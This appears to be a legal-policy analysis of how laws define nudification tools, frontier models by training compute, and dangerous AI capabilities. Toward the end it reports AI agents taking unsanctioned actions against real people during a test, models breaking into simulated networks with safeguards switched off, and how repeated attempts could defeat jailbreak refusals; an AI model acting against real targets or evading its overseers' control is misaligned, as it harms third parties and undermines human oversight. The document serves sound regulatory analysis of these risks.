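*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) goes beyond advertisements to the distribution of a tool, file-sharing software that people used overwhelmingly to copy music and films illegally. Minnesota quotes the Supreme Court's remark that when a product is so widely misused, pursuing its distributor may be the only practical remedy. But the Court's rule requires proof that the distributor meant to promote infringement, as shown by its statements or other active steps. The Court added that failing to filter would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. *Grokster* therefore supports holding toolmakers liable but undermines doing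 so without regard to intent.

Texas chose a standard closer to *knowingly provides*. Its 2025 law, as Levy and Ortutay describe it, makes the owner of a site or app liable if the owner knew that the person depicted had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly when told about it. This protects careful companies and lets victims put an owner on notice by complaining. But it does little about images the victim never hears of, and it gives owners a reason not to look for nonconsensual images.

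European drafters have tended to define tools by their purpose. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence for image generators "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, and in December 2025 the government said it would also outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools. The word "adapted" is useful for open-weight models because someone can retrain a general model on pornography without having designed it.

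In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. As announced, the ban covers systems that companies put on the market for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent such output. The announced compliance date was 2 December 2026.

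| Formula | General service with a filter | Undress app | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of nudifying | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| No substantial lawful use (*Sony*) | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Primarily designed for nudifying | Not covered | Covered | Only a version built for it |
| Marketed for nudifying | Only if the company promotes that use | Covered if openly advertised | Only versions promoted for it |
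| Knowingly provides (Texas) | After a complaint, or with other knowledge | Covered if knowledge is provable | Rarely, since the developer can't see its use |
| Lets a user nudify (Minnesota) | Covered whenever the filter fails | Covered | Unclear |
| Purpose, or no reasonable safeguards (EU) | Only if its safeguards are inadequate | Covered | Depends on what is reasonable for removable safeguards |

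It is unclear whether Minnesota's Act covers open-weight models, because it applies to someone who "owns or controls" a program and lets a user download it to nudify an image. The developer controls the model until the user downloads it, but not afterwards, when the user nudifies an image. A court could hold the developer liable for allowing the download, which would come close to banning the release of capable image models in the state.

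### Why one bad use is a poor definition of a general tool

Most of these formulas cover undress apps well, though such an app might fall outside *Sony*'s, a seller who advertises discreetly can avoid the marketing one, and the Texas one requires proof of knowledge. Covering these apps matters because, according to RAINN, 16 such websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The disagreement is about general tools, partly because of how they work.

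An image model changes a shirt into bare skin the same way it changes a coat into a shirt, by replacing one region of the picture with plausible new content. Nudification is therefore not a separate part of the model that a company can withdraw, as a shop can stop selling lock picks. A model that has learned enough about bodies to draw swimmers, surgical diagrams and classical statues has most of what it needs to make a fake nude. Minnesota emphasises xAI's admission that it can selectively disable the feature, but disabling it may only mean blocking certain requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place. Such a filter makes mistakes, and users can remove it from an open-weight model.

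A drafter who defines a general tool by its worst use therefore has to cover either the whole tool, including its lawful uses, or only the occasions when the bad use occurs. Minnesota chose the second option, and to identify those occasions it needed a list of body parts, a test of identity and a test of realism, which are the elements of a definition of an image. Moving the duty to the software company changed who is liable for a forbidden picture, but the legislature still had to define which pictures it forbade. xAI's complaints about bare chests and satire are about that definition.

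The EU's combination avoids some of this by treating the two kinds of product differently. A company breaks the rule if it builds a tool for the forbidden purpose, while the maker of a general tool has to take reasonable precautions and is not automatically responsible for each failure. Regulators will have to decide whether a filter that stops 99% of attempts counts as reasonable, but the company controls the filter and can measure how well it works before releasing the product.

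## Defining frontier models by training compute

A model that is still in training has no output to examine, whereas a court can look at a picture and decide whether it shows a nude body. Legislators who want safety tests before release have therefore mostly relied on the number of arithmetic operations a developer plans to use for training, which is available beforehand.

### Why legislators count operations

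*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) repeats the usual case for using training compute, which is that it rises with capability and risk, can be measured, is known to developers early, and can be verified by outsiders. The link with capability comes from scaling laws research, which found that models improve predictably as developers use more compute and data. Developers know the figure early because they have to reserve thousands of chips for months.

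Other easily counted inputs, such as the size of the training dataset and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), also correlate with capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that experts often consider compute the best of the three, partly because it is the hardest to manipulate. Once a company and a regulator agree on which operations to count, they are unlikely to argue about whether a training run used 3 × 10^25 operations or ten times as many.

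The thresholds count the total operations used to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the unit as operations per second, which is a common mistake. The old export controls on supercomputers did measure speed, so they applied to a machine regardless of how its owner used it, whereas a training threshold applies to a training run. A cluster that performs 10^19 useful operations per second reaches 10^26 in about 116 days, and one ten times faster takes about 12 days.

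### From Executive Order 14110 to the EU AI Act

In a legal definition, a compute threshold is necessary if no model below it counts as a frontier model, sufficient if every model above it counts, and rebuttable if a model above it is presumed to count but its developer can show that it should not.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first described a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The second applied to the reporting duties until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so training compute alone determined whether a model was covered.

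The placeholder set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". A separate threshold made sense because specialised biology models can be risky at a small size. But because of the word "primarily", a model trained 40% on genetic sequences and 60% on ordinary text would have faced only the higher threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high thresholds in later US bills to it.

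The legislature changed the definition in California's SB 1047 before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models below that threshold if they used enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

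The final version dropped the performance test and added a cost test. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so exceeding the compute threshold was no longer enough. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the change had no immediate effect, because 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million anyway. Over time, though, the May version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, while the final version would have excluded more as computing became cheaper. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* includes a clause raising the dollar figure each year with inflation, which would have narrowed the definition a little more.

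SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes this definition. Some duties apply only to developers with large revenues. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

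New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a $100 million cost threshold, and a separate $5 million threshold for models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. Later amendments largely replaced these provisions with California's. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* had warned that companies would face a patchwork if each state wrote its own definition. It also mentions a Michigan bill that sets its threshold by spending alone. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

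The EU's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold, and only as part of its test. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" based on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can then try to show that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, parameters, training data and number of users. *Legal Considerations* calls the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary, which is right unless the provider has rebutted the presumption.

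| Definition | Threshold (operations) | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Rebuttable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 (not enacted) | 10^26 | No, similar expected performance also counted | Yes | No |
| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | 10^26 | Yes | No, the model also had to cost over $100 million | No |
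| SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes, for a foundation model | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Broadly as SB 53 | Broadly as SB 53 | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No, the Commission can designate others | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes |

### Counting one model

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying three numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

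For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. The developer could train the same model on almost 42 trillion tokens before reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

"Mixture of experts" models send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula should count only those parameters, because the chips perform no operations with the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's line. An outsider who knows only the model's total size could easily count all its parameters and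 get the wrong answer of about 6 × 10^25, well above the line.

### What belongs in the count

The formula covers one training run, but developers do much more to produce a finished model. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model uses a trillion-parameter "teacher" model to generate 5 trillion tokens of synthetic training data for it. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, since the teacher only makes predictions and its parameters aren't updated. The other figures below are also invented.

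| Activity | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Teacher writes synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Versions that the developer trained and discarded | 2.0 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.06 × 10^26 |

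Every total exceeds the EU's line. The model exceeds the US line only if the teacher's own training counts.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, which has become an important way to improve performance at coding and science, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. SB 53's compute total "shall include" the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. That wording clearly covers the second row of the table. The word "include" leaves room to argue that the total covers more, but the natural meaning of "trained using" does not extend to the training of a different model.

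The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also count the compute a provider uses to generate synthetic data that is not publicly available. They accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a provider whose estimate is 8 × 10^24 could be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

Casper and colleagues would count all five rows, because each activity helped to produce the finished model. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded versions. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developer said cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs had improved V3. If a law counted compute this way, developers could move work into whichever activities were exempt.

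A complete count would have to divide the compute spent on basic research among all the later models that benefit from it, and any division would be somewhat arbitrary. A developer also cannot find out how much compute went into every free dataset it downloads. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt open resources released by others. But they suggest counting anything the developer itself released shortly beforehand, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise, it could publish a half-finished model, download it and start counting from zero.

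They would also exempt work that only reduces risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. SB 53's definition has no such exemption. This probably matters little, because refusal training usually uses a small share of total training compute, so counting it would affect only models already close to the threshold. An exemption could do more harm if developers used it to relabel ordinary training as safety work.

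Joining separate cost and compute triggers with "or" also makes avoidance harder. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer can replace human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute, with machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A project that stays under one threshold this way may exceed the other. The final SB 1047 joined its two tests with "and", so a developer could have avoided coverage by staying under either threshold.

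None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses after release. Many current models do better on hard problems if they run for longer, so two companies can get quite different performance from models trained with the same amount of compute.

### Fine-tuned models and split projects

Open-weight models also raise the question of who is responsible when one company improves another's model. If every small change created a new regulated model, a start-up that trained an open model to write legal letters could face duties meant for the largest laboratories.

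Under the final SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Commission's guidelines instead generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

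Under SB 53, the start-up's version is a frontier model if the original was, because the compute used to train the original counts toward its total. The start-up still isn't a "frontier developer", because a frontier developer must have trained or begun to train a frontier model and must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

The same wording seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so it has no frontier developer. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, which would prevent companies from deliberately splitting a project but wouldn't cover an unrelated company that downloads the first one's model.

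None of these rules covers the most worrying kind of modification, which is removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. This may take only a tiny fraction of the original compute, and Casper and colleagues note that even modest further development can change a capable model substantially.

### Frontier models below the frontier line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other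 later training.

That clarification matters for SB 53, which counts compute from the same stages. By Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California's law, even though some were among the most capable in the world when they came out. The company is probably still a frontier developer, because one or more of its models appear to exceed the threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and none for a model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway. A rival that trained only efficient models below the threshold would not be a frontier developer, and the law would not require it to publish any reports.

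The answer might change if the count included teacher models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may get some of its ability from distillation of a larger Anthropic model. If so, the accounting that Casper and colleagues propose would add at least some of the larger model's training compute, which could push Opus 4.8 over the threshold. Nesov is an outsider and is speculating, but his example shows that whether a model counts as a frontier model can depend on a counting rule that SB 53 does not clearly state.

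The Executive Order's placeholder and the final SB 1047 would both have missed the models below 10^26 operations. The bill's May 2024 version would probably have covered them, because they perform at least as well as a 10^26 model from 2024 could be expected to. The EU's presumption applies to any model that used more than 10^25. A Claude model that used 7 × 10^25 operations would be 30% below California's threshold and at seven times the EU's.

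Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations in their initial training, and now thinks that several used less than 10^26. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could determine the correct figure, but a journalist or a competitor evidently can't. This is partly because the same chip performs more operations per second at lower numerical precision. The US clauses treat every operation alike, so an estimate based on the number of chips can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

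### How quickly 10^26 ages

Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its compute totals down to avoid regulation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to about a sixth each year.

Applied to the US threshold, this gives:

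- today: 10^26
- after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25
- after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

At that rate, a model as capable as today's 10^26 models would fall below the EU's line as well after about 15 months.

The result is sensitive to this estimate, which is uncertain. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's line. Davidson (2026) also notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, mixture of experts makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A developer who scales down a frontier method may therefore save less than the calculation implies. The effect should be modest for a 36-fold reduction in compute,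 but it would grow over longer periods.

The same arithmetic shows that the May 2024 version of SB 1047 carried the opposite risk, of covering too many models, because its performance test was fixed to 2024. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, five years of sixfold annual gains would cut the cost of the same performance to about $13,000, even if chips got no cheaper. The bill would then have covered models that a student could afford to train. Covering them may be right if models of that quality are dangerous, but the bill's duties were designed for a few rich companies.

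A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more models may cross the line as computing advances, so that SB 53 covers more developers than the legislature intended. The same threshold can miss capable models trained with less compute, so the law could include a weaker model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and exclude a better one trained with 5 × 10^25.

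A legislature that wants to cover the most advanced models at any given time should normally raise the compute threshold as leading developers use more compute, while one that wants to cover any model able to cause a certain kind of harm should lower it as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 directs the annual review of its definitions towards the first aim, so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier" of development. But the law was also meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which fits the second aim better, and no single threshold can serve both aims for long.

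### Compute as a first filter

Despite these limitations, compute thresholds are best defended as a first filter. A regulator can't test every model, and a threshold quickly excludes the great majority, which are far from the frontier. The rest can then be examined more closely to determine which are dangerous. Mistakes are tolerable if exceeding the threshold only means that a company must notify a regulator and answer some questions.

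The strongest models may also still need a great deal of compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the newest methods make training about three times as efficient. If so, matching it would now take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. BackslashN is more pessimistic and fears that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be too late to stop dangerous training elsewhere. They disagree partly about how far a model can lag behind the leading ones and still be dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 operations can still cover the year's most capable model but miss the fifth most capable, which may be good enough to help with a cyberattack.

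A first filter also has to err toward including models, because a model it excludes never reaches the second stage. The EU's design works fairly well as a first filter because its threshold is low, a provider can contest the result, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. SB 53 has no way to add a model below 10^26, so its threshold is the final test as well as the first.

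Drafters could also replace compute with a measure that reflects better algorithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when a developer finds a better method as well as when it uses more compute, so improved methods would not make a limit based on loss outdated, as they do a compute threshold. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which is where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A compute total can include reinforcement learning but does not account for efficiency. Adopting loss would also give a legislature less advance warning, because a developer can only forecast a model's loss before training it.

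Some duties may need no threshold. In November 2026, an official California review recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the compute threshold less important, provided they were light enough for small companies to meet.

### A number compared with a list of techniques

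Hawaii's list of image-making methods and the 10^26 compute threshold both tie a legal duty to the technology of a particular time. The threshold becomes outdated more gradually than such a list, which a new method can suddenly make useless. Researchers can estimate how quickly a compute threshold is becoming less effective, and a legislature can fix it by changing one number.

Anyone who knew how diffusion models worked could see that Hawaii's wording didn't fit them, but the threshold's decline is harder to notice. The 10^26 clause is still as clear and easy to apply as when it passed, even though capable models now fall below it. In California's case, the public learned this only because a company chose to publish its figures.

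To slow how quickly their definitions become outdated, drafters added "similar" techniques to Hawaii's list and models of similar performance to the May 2024 version of SB 1047. These additions also make the definitions somewhat less certain. A very low compute threshold, like Hawaii's phrase "digital technology", would miss little but include a great deal that is harmless.

Updating a compute threshold may also be harder politically than it looks. Each time the US government revised its supercomputer controls in the 1990s, it raised the threshold, which freed manufacturers from a restriction. A legislature that wants to keep covering models at a given level of danger has to lower its compute threshold instead, and each reduction brings in companies that had been exempt and have strong reason to oppose the change.

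## Defining dangerous capabilities and catastrophic harm

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Some laws describe these dangers directly. Unlike a compute threshold, such a definition doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But determining whether a particular model meets it is much harder than counting training operations.

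### What the clauses describe

The first of the two definitions in Executive Order 14110 was of this kind, since it covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the full wording, which extended to models that someone could easily modify to perform that well and gave three examples of the danger:

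- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities", the test for its strictest category of general-purpose models, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention any particular danger. Capabilities are assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Annex XIII lists the seven criteria that the European Commission considers when it designates a model below the compute threshold. Some of these, such as the number of parameters, describe what went into the model. Benchmark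 results measure its ability, and the numbers of business and individual users measure its reach. Reach matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but one user is enough to cause harm with a weapon. The Act doesn't explain how to weigh the criteria.

California's SB 53 has a much more detailed clause, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" doesn't determine which models the law covers, because compute does that. It determines what a covered developer must assess, plan for and report. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

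- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislators copied this definition almost word for word when they amended the RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

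| Element | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Weapons help for non-experts, cyberattacks, evading control, or similar | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models | Expert-level weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evading control |
| Severity | "Serious risk", no figure | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
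| Causal link | The model is good at dangerous tasks | None needed | The developer's work will "materially contribute" |
| Baseline | Implied by "lowering the barrier" | Other advanced models | Leaves out information already public elsewhere |
| Safeguards | Expressly ignored | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |

### How much harm, and what caused it

How the figures in the state laws apply depends on what counts as a "single incident", which neither law defines. Suppose a model releases a computer worm that destroys $200,000 worth of data at each of 10,000 companies. The total damage of $2 billion exceeds the threshold if the outbreak counts as one incident, but not if each break-in counts separately.

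The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. If a hospital chain spends $400 million on repairs after an attack and its shares lose $3 billion, only the repairs count, and the damage is below the threshold.

The causal link is looser than in New York's original version. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the earlier RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The difference matters in a hypothetical case where 100 groups try to make a biological weapon. Ten would succeed with only the internet, and those ten plus four more would succeed with a model's help.

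With the model's help, 14 of the 100 groups carry out attacks, and ten would have done so without it, so the model caused four attacks. But the chance that any one of the 14 would have happened anyway is ten in 14, or about 71%, so a court that asked whether the model probably made the difference would answer no every time. A "probable consequence" test does not cover this case either, because 86 of the groups fail even with help. "Materially contribute" can cover it, which makes it the better phrase for rare disasters with several causes. However, neither law explains how large a contribution must be to count as material, or how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as material.

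Both state laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Without the last five words, a developer could claim the exclusion for dangerous instructions because an earlier model had already provided them. The wording doesn't settle what counts as the source when someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website. A developer could argue that it is the website, and a regulator could argue that it is the model.

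The exclusion also covers only information, such as a textbook's description of how to grow cells. It doesn't cover help that a textbook can't provide, such as suggesting what went wrong with a failed culture based on a photograph, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

The Executive Order's phrase "lowering the barrier" implies a comparison, but the order didn't specify a baseline, such as the internet or rival models. If the baseline included rival models, the first model to make weapons much easier to build would qualify, but an equally capable one released a month later might not.

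### Which user

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that came close to testing the order's first example. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 chosen at random had access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The control group matches SB 53's baseline well because it had public sources other than foundation models.

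Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Among people with AI access, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

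This result would not show that the models "substantially" lowered the barrier for non-experts, although it doesn't rule that out. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. SB 53's first example, "expert-level assistance," concerns the quality of the help, and models of that period were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The same model could therefore meet California's description without meeting the order's, because a novice may be unable to use expert advice or to notice when it is wrong.

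The trial used models that are now well over a year old, so it can't show how today's models would perform. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist with bad intentions might gain much more than a novice, and California's wording covers such a user, while the wording of the order's first example does not.

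### Which test

The evidence of capability is much stronger in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation company networks and lets models attack them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a business network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in.

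GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the pace of progress surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

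Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, reported less dramatic results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Its higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Based on AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra would qualify under a law covering models that can "compromise a well-defended network", but it would not qualify if the law's standard were Irregular's top level. The order's phrase "powerful offensive cyber operations" doesn't make clear which standard applies.

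### With safeguards or without

Under Executive Order 14110, a model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. That is a sensible rule for deciding which models deserve attention, because users may get around the safeguards and someone who steals the model may remove them. It also means a developer can't escape the definition by improving its safeguards.

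SB 53 is harder to interpret. Its definition refers to the risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which seems to mean the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions. But under the section on safety frameworks, a large developer first decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk and then describes its precautions. The most natural reading is that capability means what the model can do without safeguards, while risk takes them into account. The drafters could have made this explicit in one sentence, as the order did.

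Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, makes a similar choice to the order's. One part of its definition of a frontier model covers any model that would be capable of causing a death, severe psychological harm or serious disruption to infrastructure if it "were to operate without meaningful human control". This severity threshold is so low that almost any chatbot that answers medical questions might meet it. The low threshold matters less than it would in a licensing law, because the bill only allows people to sue after they have suffered harm, and they must still prove that the model was defective.

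### One model under two clauses

GPT-6 Astra shows how widely the answers can differ. This example assumes that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that SB 53 applies to it.

| Question | Executive Order's cyber example | SB 53's cyberattack clause |
|---|---|---|
| Does AISI's result count, with safeguards off? | Yes | As evidence of capability, but perhaps not of the remaining risk |
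| What if a criminal directs the model closely? | Covered | Not covered |
| How bad must the outcome be? | A serious risk to security | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Does the model fit? | Very probably | Uncertain |

The case is fairly easy to decide under the order's clause. AISI attacked only one network, but Irregular's challenges involved a range of real products, and the two sets of tests together show automated attacks on varied targets.

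SB 53's clause on cyberattacks is limited to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". A ransomware gang that directs a model step by step against a hospital is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the clause. The weapons clause has no such limit, so the law covers a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent but apparently not one that helps a gang shut down a hospital. That is odd, unless the legislature was concerned only with attacks that a model carries out by itself.

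OpenAI reports that in its tests of Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests that tried to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83%. The true figure could be far lower, because a trick that fails once will often fail again and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. SB 53 leaves it to the developer, in the first instance, to decide whether the figure is low enough to make the remaining risk immaterial.

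The severity figure can also exclude events that a government would surely want to know about. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test. The institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. OpenAI stresses that the conditions in such outside tests did not reflect ordinary use of its models.

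Agents that attack the wrong targets have arguably evaded their user's control. But under SB 53, such an attack would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk unless the damage approached $1 billion or people were hurt. It would probably not be a reportable "critical safety incident" on other grounds either, because the category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the one for deceptive models covers deception of the developer, not of an outside tester. A legislature could keep the $1 billion threshold for planning duties and set a much lower one for incident reports.

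### Tests that stop working

A legislature could write a named test into its definition, but capability tests soon become too easy to tell models apart. Once two models have solved AISI's hardest network on every attempt, their results can't show which of them is more dangerous, and the same test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem with its best-known measure, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's method relies on people doing the same tasks, so the comparison becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer.

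Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR has added open-ended tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such expert judgement may be the best measure available, but a company would have a strong incentive to dispute a judgement that placed legal duties on it.

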